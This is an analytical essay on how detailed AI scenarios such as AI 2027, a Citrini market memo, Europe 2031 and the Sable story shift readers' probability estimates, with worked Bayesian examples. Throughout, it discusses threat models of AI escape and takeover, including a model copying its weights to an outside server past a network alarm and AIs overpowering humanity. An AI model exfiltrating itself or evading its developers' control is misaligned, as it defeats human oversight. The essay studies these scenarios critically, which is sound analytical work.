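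When the events are real, sceptics can question the motives of whoever reports them instead of calling the story fiction. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asks whether the news was a "real worry or marketing", and in it the analyst Chirag Mehta joked that Anthropic was boasting of having done better than OpenAI. This objection is closer to Appel and Maleckar's "fake" label than to "fiction". More technical detail would not answer it, since a company seeking publicity could supply plenty, but independent checking might. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examine the records and interview its employees.

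The incidents also prompted a column by Finn (2026), the director of Arizona State University's Center for Science and the Imagination. In *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, he says that AI has always been "a science fictional idea", partly because its developers are trying to build something that we don't really understand in humans. He does not mean that people should dismiss it. He adds that developers train AI models on stories about AI, so stories about what AI might be influence what it becomes.

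If Finn is right, a claim's resemblance to fiction could be a reason to think it slightly more likely, because a model trained on thousands of stories about escaping AIs might imitate them, as HQU does in Branwen's story. Finn points out that Anthropic has trained some models on stories about AI assistants that give sound advice in ethically ambiguous situations. But the 2026 incidents are not evidence that fiction has made models dangerous. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause, and when a model is told to break into a computer, the instruction is enough to explain why it tries.

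## What happened when realistic AI scenarios reached large audiences?

Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website within a few weeks of its launch in April 2025, far more than have taken part in experiments on AI stories. Two later scenarios also spread widely. Citrini Research's memo, written as if in June 2028, held Wall Street's attention for a week in February 2026, and *Europe 2031* drew attention from European policymakers that June. Nobody appears to have asked readers of any of the three scenarios to estimate its probability before and after reading. The available evidence is what the authors claimed, how likely they thought it was, and what readers said and did afterwards.

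### AI 2027 and its dates

AI 2027 tells its story month by month. AI agents improve gradually until 2027, when those built by OpenBrain, a fictional American company, become good enough at programming to speed up AI research. By early 2028 they far surpass people. China steals the leading American model, and the arms race that follows tempts both countries to cut corners on safety. In one of the two endings, the AIs kill everyone in 2030.

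The website also has research supplements, interactive graphs and the code for a simulation. AI 2027 opens by stating that "our goal is predictive accuracy", although it adds that it depicts one of many possible futures. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that this aim separates the scenario from fiction, since most fiction writers want to entertain or to prove a point.

Kokotajlo had also predicted AI's next five years in a 2021 blog post. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander calls that post a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history. For example, Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in 2022, and the wave of AI propaganda he predicted never came. Readers who knew this record had some reason to take his next forecast seriously.

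The AI 2027 team was less confident in its dates than the title suggests. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the single most likely year for the intelligence explosion, but his median was 2028, meaning he saw a 50% chance of it happening by then. His co-authors' medians were later. Alexander told readers to think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", so a reader who trusted the team completely would have given progress at that speed or faster about a 20% chance, and the plot as a whole far less.

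A forecaster's most likely year for an event can easily come well before her median year. Suppose she gives the event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 43% later or never. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029, and she thinks there is a 70% chance that the event will not have happened by the end of 2027.

AI Futures Project complains in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied it had been confident about 2027. Inc's headline was "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", though humanity does not die out that year in the scenario. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s rather than 2027. The group objects to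 such comparisons, which set its old most likely year against newer median estimates.

These reports are the best sign that people considered AI 2027 more certain than its authors did. But they show what journalists thought Kokotajlo believed, not how likely the journalists or their readers thought the story was.

Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland moved their median forecasts later during 2025. The table shows when each expected AI to be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

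| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The forecasts moved earlier again in 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought forward his median for a related milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the original timelines, writes in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) that the authors drifted towards its more cautious position during 2025 and then moved sharply back.

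As of late November, the AI Futures Project's latest forecast was from 16 August 2026. In it, the project estimates that AI has progressed at about 70–90% of the speed in the story. At 75% of that speed, AI would reach the programming milestone in mid-2027. According to a reader's comment on the project's post, Kokotajlo's new forecast for expert-level AI has a median of November 2028, a most likely year of 2028, and a 23% chance by the end of 2027. These forecasts assume that no government slows AI down.

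After publication, Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later, then about two years earlier, so it is again close to where it started. Someone who read only the story would have seen 2027 throughout.

### Thriller or forecast?

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, made the best-known case that AI 2027 persuades more through its form than its content. He calls it masterful at making a nightmare vivid, and says that it is "written like a thriller" but "crafted to look like science", with graphs and citations. He compares readers' reaction to the Linda problem, in which added detail makes a claim seem more likely, and objects that AI 2027 gives no estimate of how likely any other scenario is.

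Marcus, with help from the novelist Ewan Morrison, also identifies techniques that hide gaps in the argument. OpenBrain builds a series of increasingly capable systems, from Agent-1 to Agent-5, but Marcus finds no real account of how it builds the later ones. Where readers might expect to learn how Agent-3 works, they learn that the President has seen it in a briefing, which makes it seem real without explaining how anyone could build it.

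Marcus then tries to put a number on the story. He supposes that the worst ending depends on eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance, which he considers generous. The chance of all eight is

0.05⁸ ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹¹

or about one in 26 billion. The result depends almost entirely on the 5%. If each development had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the answer would be 0.4%, a hundred million times higher. The developments are not independent either, since a company whose AI already does research better than people is more likely to build the next system.

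He also argues that if one development arrives late, all the later ones move back. That is a good reason to doubt the dates, but a catastrophe would still matter if it came in 2040. His calculation therefore applies to the full story much more than to the outcome.

Events have also gone against some of Marcus's doubts. He expected agents like Agent-1 to spend years as demonstrations that still needed debugging. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them about four times as fast at programming, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. The AI Futures Project suspects that this estimate is too high, and Kokotajlo's own figure is two. Even so, agents became useful much sooner than Marcus expected, though somewhat later than in the story.

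By its authors' own grading, the story got some things clearly wrong. In the story, China merges its AI projects into one national effort in mid-2026, which has not happened. The story's accurate predictions about programming in 2026 are only weak evidence for its ending, which depends on what much more capable AIs would want and whether people could stop them.

### A curve that reaches infinity

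The supplements were supposed to give readers reasons to believe the dates. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of an AI company's best engineer much faster and more cheaply. Part of the model extends a trend in METR's measurements of AI "time horizons". A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given success rate.

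In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym went through the code and published a critique almost as long as the supplement. He objected most to a curve that the forecasters had given about a 40% chance of being right. AI starts with a time horizon of 15 minutes, which doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for infinitely many doublings is then

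4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

On this curve, AI becomes able to do tasks of any length in less than four years, no matter how short the tasks it can do now are. Someone who ran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds still got 2026 as the most likely year for superhuman coders, although the median moved to 2035. The forecasters never used the infinite part of the curve, because their model stops at the superhuman coder. But the 10% had a large effect on the result, and the forecasters had treated it as a known number.

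The critic found two other problems that would mislead a reader who trusted the graphs. A widely shared graph of the forecast showed a curve that the model had not produced. The supplement described fitting a curve to AI scores on a benchmark, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgment. He also drew six defensible fits to METR's data. On some, superhuman coders arrived within a year, and on one they never arrived.

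Kokotajlo and Lifland paid their critic a $500 bounty for finding mistakes, apologised for the graph and dropped one of their arguments. They kept their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. An updated version of the model had later medians, 2029 and 2030, but still put the chance of superhuman coders by 2027 at about 25–40%. They also defended using judgment where data were lacking, and said their model was flawed but the least bad one available. Lifland's own median for expert-level AI moved from 2031 to 2033 that July, partly because of corrections to the model.

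How much the critique should change a reader's mind depends on why she believed the dates. If she thought the graphs simply extended measured trends, she had given them too much weight. She had less reason to change her mind if she believed the dates because well-informed people with a good record had sincerely offered them, though the mistakes were some evidence that those people had been careless. Someone who saw the graphs but not the code couldn't easily tell whether the dates came from measured trends or from the forecasters' judgment.

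### Reaching the vice president

According to Axios' *First look* (2026), US vice president JD Vance read AI 2027. Marcus wrote only that Vance "claims to have read it". Either way, people at the top of the American government knew of the scenario. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's team published a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research and forcing AI companies to be more open. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee that September.

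This is evidence that the story influenced what officials discuss, but not of how likely they think it is, since people also read scenarios closely to reject them. A higher credence would not necessarily lead them to support the authors' policies either. Two officials could each raise their credence by ten points after reading AI 2027, and one might then want to slow AI down while the other wanted their country to build superhuman AI first. Marcus argues that stories of imminent superhuman AI help companies like OpenAI raise money and encourage both the United States and China to race.

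### The memo from June 2028

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research and its co-author Alap Shah published a scenario written as a "macro memo" looking back from June 2028, in a format like the ones investors read every week. In the scenario, the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% by then and unemployment has reached 10.2% (Fortune, 2026). Companies have replaced white-collar workers with AI agents, and the workers have stopped spending. The familiar format and the precise unemployment figure make the memo seem technically realistic, but nobody in 2026 could know unemployment in 2028 to a tenth of a percentage point.

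In the preface, Citrini Research calls the memo a scenario rather than a prediction and says it isn't "AI doomer fan-fiction". The stated aim is to prepare readers for "left tail risks", bad outcomes that investors consider unlikely. The preface gives no probability, so readers had to decide for themselves whether the scenario had a 10% chance of happening or a 0.1% chance.

Share prices fell on Monday 23 February. In *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, the newsletter writer Linas reports that IBM lost nearly 13% and the investment firm KKR lost 9%, and that 16 million people read the memo on X. Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008, was among those who shared it, adding, "And you think I'm bearish."

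Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) says the dip may be the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". The word "partly" matters because AI had already set off several waves of selling over the previous year, some from fear of cheaper Chinese competitors and others from fear of a bubble. Investors who fear a bubble think AI will earn less than people hope, whereas in the Citrini memo AI works so well that it ruins the economy. Either fear can lead investors to sell, so a fall in prices does not show which one made them do so.

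The falls in individual shares are even harder to attribute. KKR's fall fits the memo's story, because KKR has a large private credit business and Linas notes that private credit defaults in the memo spread through the financial system. But a company's shares can also drop on news about its own business, and a list of the day's biggest losers does not show why each one fell.

Critics soon attacked the memo's plausibility. Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, one of the largest trading firms on Wall Street, published a rebuttal based on current economic data. Linas objected that the scenario required the economy to change 10 to 12 times faster than it ever had, while every force that would normally limit the damage failed at once. A reader could accept this objection to the combination of events and still expect AI to destroy many office jobs more slowly.

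In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Paul Krugman compared investors' reaction to the memo with that of Americans who mistook Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion for news. Media historians have argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated that panic. The comparison is imperfect because a listener who tuned in late could think Martians had landed, but no investor could mistake a memo dated June 2028 for a report of past events. Anyone who sold because of the memo was reacting to a possible future, or to other investors.

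### *Europe 2031*

*Europe 2031* opens in Washington in March 2031. A woman called Caroline splashes cold water on her face in a bathroom and waits for her hands to stop shaking, while six people down the corridor decide the fate of Europe. The story centres on an ultimatum, which Peder Schaefer (2026) describes in *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*. The US vice president demands control of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines used to produce advanced chips. If Europe refuses, the United States will cut off its access to American computing power.

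The story then goes back to 2025 to show how Europe got there. The 18,000-word scenario appeared on 11 June 2026, according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. AI researchers, investors and think-tank staff wrote it, some of whom have advised political leaders or helped shape European AI law. They thank the writer Tom Chivers for turning "a dry scenario into an engaging story", much as Alexander had rewritten AI 2027. If the dry version still exists, researchers could use it to test how much the storytelling adds.

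*Europe 2031* says it is not predicting the future, but its introduction makes a strong claim about it. The introduction refers to Europe's "impending slide into irrelevance" and says that without an extremely ambitious political programme, Europe "will lose the ability to shape its own future". The disclaimer applies to the full story, including Caroline and the phone call, but not to the claim about where Europe will end up unless it changes course. A reader who takes "not a prediction" to cover everything in the text would underestimate the authors' confidence in that outcome.

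They give no probability for the outcome in that introduction, and they want to persuade Europeans to act. Co-author Judith Dada writes in her post about *Europe 2031* that most of Europe has not yet absorbed what AI is about to do to it. Among other things, the authors want Europe to accept "ugly trade-offs" and build leverage instead of relying entirely on a few grand projects.

ARY News' *Europe's viral doomsday scenario explained* (2026) reports that the scenario went viral and caused controversy among EU policymakers. But it appeared just one day before the Trump administration decided to block Anthropic's new model, Fable. A policymaker who grew more worried that week about depending on American AI may have been reacting to the scenario, the decision, or both. The decision was also much better evidence for that worry than the scenario was, because it showed that an American government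 was willing to restrict an AI model.

The timing probably also helped the story spread, since journalists had a new reason to write about it. If so, reader or article counts would partly measure interest in the news about Fable.

### Attention, fear and share prices

Attention is a poor measure of credence because people share stories that they find frightening, clever or absurd. Linas's figure of 16 million readers probably comes from the view counter on X, which also counts people who scrolled past the first lines. Attention to one scenario may not even make a subject more important to the public. The AI Futures Project had predicted that AI would become a more prominent public concern, and it calls this its biggest error so far, because the survey it had chosen as a measure showed no increase. (The authors suspect that they chose the wrong survey.)

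People can also become more afraid of an event without thinking it more likely, as viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow* did. The danger in *Europe 2031* is serious enough that a diplomat who gave the ultimatum a 2% chance might still circulate the story and ask for a plan. Someone who saw only her request could not tell whether she thought the chance was 2% or 60%.

Share prices look like a better measure because investors lose money when they are wrong. But a price combines how likely investors think an event is with how much they would lose if it happened. As a rough guide,

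fall in price ≈ rise in probability × loss if it happens

In the memo, the S&P 500 falls by 38%. If reading it made investors think this was 3 percentage points more likely, the index should fall by about 1.1%. Investors could have good reason to sell while still thinking the scenario very unlikely.

The same formula suggests that beliefs about the memo cannot explain all of IBM's 13% fall. If the scenario would halve IBM's value, investors would have had to raise the probability they gave it by about 26 percentage points over a weekend for the memo alone to justify the fall. Other news may have been responsible, or investors may have been responding to each other.

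That response can be rational. Imagine a trader who gives the memo's scenario a 1% chance both before and after reading it, but expects the memo to scare enough shareholders on Monday to push a $100 share down to $94 for a few days. She can make $6 a share by selling at $100 and buying back at $94. A second trader may sell only because he expects people like her to sell. The price can fall even if every trader thinks the memo is nonsense, as long as each expects the others to sell.

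Citadel Securities' rebuttal could likewise have steadied prices by convincing investors that the memo was wrong, or merely by convincing them that other investors would think so.

The publishers of these scenarios could have measured belief directly, at little expense, by asking some randomly chosen visitors for a probability before the story and others after it. A website with almost a million visitors could detect a change of one or two percentage points even if only a small share of them answered. Visitors would not be typical of the public, and those who gave up halfway through would be missing from the second group, but the answers would at least be about what they believed.

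## How much should a realistic story change a reader's beliefs?

Even if AI 2027 had measured how much it changed its readers' credence, someone would still have had to work out how much it should have. That depends on what a reader already knew. She may not have known a relevant fact, such as that a model is a set of files, or she may never have thought of the route the story describes. She may also have doubted that anyone could describe such an event from beginning to end without contradiction.

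Showing that an AI escape is possible doesn't justify much of a change in belief. Someone who was certain that a program can't leave a building has to give up that certainty after reading the Marlow passage, because nothing in it is impossible. But she can still think an escape is very unlikely, since even a one-in-a-billion event is possible. A reader who already gave an AI escape a 4% chance learns nothing from being shown that it could happen.

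A new fact can justify a larger change, and probability theory limits how large. If a route can only happen when a certain fact is true, then for someone who learns that fact,

new P(route) = old P(route) / old P(fact)

Suppose a reader already thought it 90% likely that a program with the right password could copy a whole model. Learning that this is true should raise her credence in Marlow's route from 1% to only about 1.1%. If she had thought it 25% likely, her credence should rise to 4%. In the opening example, her credence did rise from 1% to 4%. The facts in the passage justify that rise only if she had thought it no more than 25% likely that all of them were true. The formula works only for facts that are true outside the story, so it doesn't apply to the 200-gigabyte alarm.

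### A route the reader had overlooked

A story can also justify a rise without containing any new facts. Suppose a reader gives some outcome a 5% chance, and a story then describes a route she had never considered. She thinks it over and gives that route a 2% chance, independently of the others. The outcome fails to happen only if all the old routes fail (95%) and the new one fails too (98%), so its probability is now

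1 − (0.95 × 0.98) ≈ 6.9%

A reader who grows more worried after a detailed story may have corrected an estimate that was too low, as Loosemore thought the students who read about the Californian earthquake might have done. Her increased worry therefore doesn't prove that she committed the conjunction fallacy.

The right figure may still be lower than 6.9%, because a careful person's 5% already includes some probability for routes she hasn't thought of. If she had set aside two of her five percentage points for such routes, and Marlow's route is the kind she meant them to cover, her total should stay at about 5% because she had already counted it.

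The routes may also depend on each other. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI systems will try to escape. If they try, the routes the reader already knew have a 50% chance of working and the new route has a 20% chance, so the overall chances are 5% and 2%. The chance that at least one route works if they try is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8), or 60%, and the overall chance of escape is 10% of that, or 6%. However many routes authors add, the total can't go above 10% unless the reader also raises her estimate of the chance that AI systems will try.

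The reader has to supply the 2% herself. The story gives her something to estimate, but if she bases her estimate on how vividly she remembers the story, she repeats the mistakes that Carroll and Koehler described.

### Why a convincing story is weak evidence

Some readers go further and mistakenly treat a convincing story about an AI escape as evidence that escapes are fairly likely. A skilled author can write convincingly about many futures, including most of those that will never happen.

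Bayes' rule shows how weak this evidence usually is. Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance to the view that AI escapes are likely. If that view is right, there is a 90% chance that a good author who tries can write a convincing story about one. If it's wrong, the author can invent a few convenient circumstances and still has an 80% chance. After reading a convincing story, the reader should give the view

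(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 11%

If the author would succeed only 30% of the time when the view is wrong, the same calculation gives 25%. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often authors make unlikely futures convincing. The result depends on the ratio between the two success rates, and a reader can improve that ratio by setting a higher standard. A layperson is easy to convince whether or not escapes are likely. Ten security engineers assigned to find flaws would be harder to convince, especially if escapes really were unlikely.

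An author's failure to write a convincing story can be stronger evidence than a success. With the 90% and 80% from the first example, a reader who learns that a good author tried and failed to write a convincing escape should lower their credence from 10% to about 5%. But readers rarely hear about stories that authors abandoned.

Authors also choose details for reasons unrelated to probability. Part II of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells the story of Sable, an AI that escapes from the company Galvanic and eventually wipes out humanity. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose it because it is "plausible and easy to write". They expect the real future to be full of strange details that would seem absurd in a story, so they call theirs "more plausible, and thus less realistic". Elsewhere on the site, they explain that they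 made Galvanic fairly careful "to provide a challenge to Sable".

Retelling a story can add another round of such choices. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains how a video version changed the book's story. The makers simplified the plot to fit it into 40 minutes along with the book's arguments, and they made Sable more like current AI systems. In the book, Sable reasons in raw strings of numbers, which today's most powerful models don't do. The change makes the story more familiar to viewers in 2026, but it can't make the book's version of events more probable.

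AI 2027 seems less open to this objection because it did not start from an ending. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that he and his co-authors wrote down, at each point, their best guess of what was most likely to happen next. A story written this way can still reach an unlikely ending. Suppose that after a warning sign there is a 40% chance that the company carries on, a 30% chance that it pauses and a 30% chance that the government steps in. Carrying on leads to disaster, and a pause or government action prevents it. An author who follows the most likely continuation will write about a disaster, even though the chance of disaster is only 40%.

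### Testing a policy by writing it out

Kokotajlo's team also uses scenarios to test policy proposals, a purpose that suits scenarios better. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025) argues that anyone who proposes an AI policy should try to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. Many proposals that sound good in the abstract turn out to have serious flaws when somebody has to write down what happens next.

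One example is retraining workers whose jobs AI has taken. Retraining worked tolerably well for earlier technologies because workers could move to jobs machines couldn't do. Someone writing a scenario in which AI can do all office work has to decide where the workers go. If they move to manual jobs, the author also has to decide how long AI researchers take to automate those.

In another example, the team wanted one of their own stories to have the United States and China agree to pause AI development, but realised that neither country could check whether the other was keeping its word, because much of the technology for checking did not exist. They added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop that technology, and changed their real policy priorities to match.

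This method works because it relies on failed attempts to write a scenario. AI Futures Project writes that a plausible scenario in which a policy works "isn't enough" to show that the policy is good, but that being unable to write one is a serious warning. The team compares this to asking construction firms for a blueprint, since a firm shouldn't win the contract without one, though having one isn't sufficient.

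The team also concedes most of the dangers psychologists would raise. A scenario doesn't show readers which details matter or, as Yudkowsky complained of fiction, how confident its authors are in each part. Writing in detail can make authors overconfident about parts they glossed over and the future they described easier to imagine than others. The team argues that scenarios still reduce confusion more than abstract arguments do, but gives no evidence for this.

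A policy can also fail the test because of the scenario rather than a flaw in the policy. The team imagines a law that makes AI companies liable for harm in the world of AI 2027, where an American company with a possibly disloyal AI is two months ahead of its Chinese rival. The threat of a lawsuit hardly matters there, but the team accepts that it might matter a great deal if the main danger were criminals misusing AI. If a reader gives a future like AI 2027 a 20% chance, a law that fails in it could still be worth having for the other 80%.

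Governments and think tanks often deal with this by using several scenarios. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office, combines six major uncertainties into five contrasting futures. CFG's *AI Preparedness*, a European report, examines twenty policy options across futures that range from a plateau in AI progress to AI systems that improve themselves, and warns against relying heavily on one outcome. Testing policies against several futures makes the policies more robust, but readers shouldn't treat the five British futures as a forecast whose probabilities add up to 100%. GO-Science points out that they aren't mutually exclusive and that the real future will contain parts of each.

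AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* applies the method to the team's whole plan for delaying superintelligence. In the story, the American and Chinese governments agree to monitor each other's AI research. The team calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that America makes wise choices "by narrative fiat", while its rivals have to behave believably.

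A reader could easily finish the story too hopeful because of this. The plan's chance of success is

P(success) = P(governments adopt it) × P(it works if they adopt it)

and the story is mostly about the second part. If a reader thinks the plan would work 60% of the time but gives adoption a 10% chance, she should expect it to succeed 6% of the time. Having spent hours in a world where the president has already agreed, she may remember the 60%.

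Publishing the story did expose weaknesses. One reader objected that it leaves out a government takeover of the AI companies, which he thought politically tempting and legally possible. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he might regret having almost nothing important happen before the deal with China, since he now thinks serious regulation at home would probably have to come first. Neither of them would have found much to object to in a bare recommendation to make a deal with China.

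Other readers questioned the team's main check on a scenario, which is whether every country and company in it is acting in its own interest. One commented that leaders act on ego and whim, so a plan that assumes governments are rational will mislead. Kokotajlo replied on the AI Futures Project blog that he doesn't claim everyone is rational. He counts it against a plan if it works only when a leader acts against their own interests, unless the plan's author has an argument that the leader will. That seems right, but a critic who finds such a weakness still has to estimate how much it lowers the plan's chances.

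### Many routes to one ending

Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, predict the outcome of their story but not the events leading to it. In *Resources for Part II*, they write that a few plausible choices are enough to make any particular path very unlikely. They think the outcome is easier to predict because "many paths lead to the same destination", and they call such a prediction an easy call.

The logic is sound. If an outcome could happen by 100 mutually exclusive routes, each with a 0.9% chance, a story describing any one route would be more than 99% likely to be wrong, but the outcome would have a 90% chance. Chess, a comparison the authors often use, works the same way. When a beginner plays the best chess program, we can't predict the moves, but we know the program will win.

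It is hard to show that the future of AI is such a case. People know how the chess game will end because they have seen thousands of others. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* argues that chess is a poor model anyway, because wars and elections may be too complex for anyone to understand and control perfectly, however clever they are.

More stories wouldn't settle the question either. Yudkowsky and Soares write that ten or a hundred stories might be more convincing than one, but if the same authors choose them all, the stories may share an assumption. Each has to include an AI that wants something incompatible with human survival and becomes powerful enough to get it. If a reader gives the first condition a 50% chance, and the second a 60% chance given the first, the outcome can't be more than 30% likely by these routes, however many stories share those two conditions.

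Only arguments about those conditions can move her above 30%. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, writing that the arguments in Part I of the book "ultimately carry the case", not the details of the story. A reader who rejects Part I therefore has little reason to change her mind because of Sable, and critics have good reason to concentrate on Part I. Barnett and colleagues object that it relies on an analogy between evolution and AI training instead of evidence about AI. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also thinks the book leaves its thesis unproven.

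Scott Alexander, who accepts much of Part I, found that the story made the book's case look weaker. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he objects to the story's use of a new technique that makes Sable much more intelligent when it runs on more chips. He calls this an "extra unjustified assumption" because it replaces several years of gradual improvement across many AIs with a single leap that nobody has time to notice. He writes that if the authors think the leap is likely, they should argue for it.

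On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this by listing other ways the story could have begun. One has no breakthrough. AI systems slowly take over more of the economy while people patch each problem as it appears, until the AIs can push humanity aside. So the outcome doesn't depend on Sable's technique. But a few sentences can't show why years of patching would fail, and Alexander disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares largely about what people would do with those years. He puts the probability of catastrophe below 25% and guesses that they put it around 95–99%.

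Yudkowsky and Soares invite unconvinced readers to write an equally detailed story of their own. They say hopeful stories tend to make the AI "unrealistically easy to align" or unrealistically weak. Writing one could be useful, because a reader who gets stuck will discover what she had been assuming. But she may disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about what is realistic, and they would have to go back to the arguments in Part I to settle that.

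### What everyone else is doing

Stories can make an outcome seem too likely by leaving out the people who would try to prevent it. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticises AI 2027 for this in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). In the ending where everyone dies, the leading AI gains enormous powers within a few years while everybody else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet AI 2027 also predicts that the same world will have cured cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that a civilisation capable of this should be much harder to kill.

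He starts with the biological weapons that kill nearly everyone in the story. Better air filtering and ultraviolet light might cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of four. Tests that quickly tell people they are infected might cut it by three, and stronger immune systems by 1.5. Together that is

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

which he thinks is enough to stop even measles. It is only just enough, since a person with measles can infect up to about 18 others where nobody is immune. An engineered disease might spread more easily, and the three measures might overlap. But Buterin doesn't need a perfect defence. He argues that if an attack has a high chance of even partly failing, an AI that is already powerful may decide not to risk it.

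He grants that these defences depend on three conditions. The leading AI must not control every police force and army, it must not be able to hack all the defences at once, and it must not persuade people that they don't need any. If each condition had a 70% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the chance of all three holding would be about 34%.

Kokotajlo answered in *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a discussion on LessWrong. He sees no contradiction in the story, because he imagines that the leading AIs absorb or crush their competitors in 2028, and that nearly all the new technology then comes from AIs working together towards the wrong goals. He agrees that Buterin's defences could stop a sudden strike from killing everyone, but not that they would win the war that followed. Even with a power grid that nobody could hack, France would have to defeat an army of robots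 built by the American and Chinese economies to survive.

Buterin also hopes officials will have a slightly weaker AI of their own to protect them from manipulation by the strongest one. Kokotajlo asks where officials would get one, since in the story the only comparable AI is Chinese and can't be trusted either. Other commenters disagree about what several untrustworthy AIs would do. Lukas Finnveden expects them to cooperate against humanity and share the gains. Tom Davidson thinks one of them might make a deal with humans and inform on the rest.

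Kokotajlo's reply is coherent, but it relies on something he says AI 2027 "didn't say" either way. A reader could not have known that the ending depended on a few AIs controlling nearly all new technology. Buterin's criticism is most valuable for exposing that assumption, whether or not his lamps and filters would work.

Once a reader knows about the assumption, she can put a number on it. Suppose she had been 95% sure that hostile superhuman AIs would succeed in killing everyone. She now thinks there is a 60% chance that a few AIs would control the technology, in which case she keeps her 95%, and a 40% chance that control would be more spread out, in which case she gives them 30%. Her new estimate is

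0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 30% = 69%

That lowers the probability of the ending by about a quarter, though Buterin writes that both his arguments and AI 2027 are speculative.

Kokotajlo invited Buterin to write a five-page scenario showing how the defences would succeed. Buterin's critique prompted a LessWrong user to write one, *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*. Its existence is weak evidence, as AI 2027's is, because people can write both kinds of story. Comparing the two is more useful, because a reader can look for the point where they diverge and ask what would decide which way events go.

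### Checking the Marlow passage

To check whether a story has moved her too far, a reader can start by writing down its outcome with a deadline and without the plot. The reader of the Marlow passage, who raised her estimate of the chance of an AI escape from 4% to 7% after reading the detailed version, would write that within ten years, a copy of an AI system will be running where its developers can't stop it.

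Next, she should mark the details that bear on this outcome. She can easily test a detail by changing it and seeing what else changes. Moving the cluster from Rotterdam to Lima makes no difference, and neither does giving Ilse Brandt the weekend off, unless Brandt would have looked at the disk. The password and the alarm do matter. Authors can also tell readers which details matter. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, another scenario on the AI Futures Project's blog, explains in its introduction that the story would unfold similarly in 2030 or 2035, because it depends more on how fast AI improves than on when the improvement begins.

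She should also look for missing steps. The passage never gives Marlow a reason to leave. It also stops when the copy starts up in Rotterdam. The outcome requires that nobody can switch the copy off, but Brandt could still discover it on Monday and ask the cluster's owner to do so.

She can then estimate each step, assuming that the earlier ones have happened.

| Step, at some point in the next ten years | Her estimate | What she can base it on |
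|---|---|---|
| A company gives a model access to an outside server for its work | 90% | How companies already use AI |
| A model with such access tries to copy itself out | 20% | Research on how models behave, since the passage has no evidence |
| It sends out all its weights before anyone stops it | 30% | How real companies watch their networks, not the invented alarm |
| The copy keeps running where its developers can't stop it | 40% | How quickly companies find and shut down rented computers |

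These multiply to about 2.2%, compared with the 4% she gave Marlow's route just after reading. The steps should be few and describe real obstacles. If she cut the first step into five smaller ones and cautiously gave each 80%, that step would fall from 90% to about 33%, and the story would look little more than a third as likely even though she had learned nothing. Alexander warns in his review that people can use such chains to dismiss a danger. He finds it hard to choose honest numbers that put the worst AI outcome in the next decade below 5–10%.

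Now she should look for ways to block the route. In *AI 2040*, secure data centres limit their connections so tightly that sending out a model's weights would take decades. If Marlow's company allowed only 270 megabytes a day, the copying would take about 20 years instead of eleven days. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions other defences, such as a major effort to improve cybersecurity across the internet. The reader hadn't thought of limiting connections. She doubts that every company will do it, but she lowers her probability for the third step from 30% to 20%, which reduces the probability of the whole route to 1.4%.

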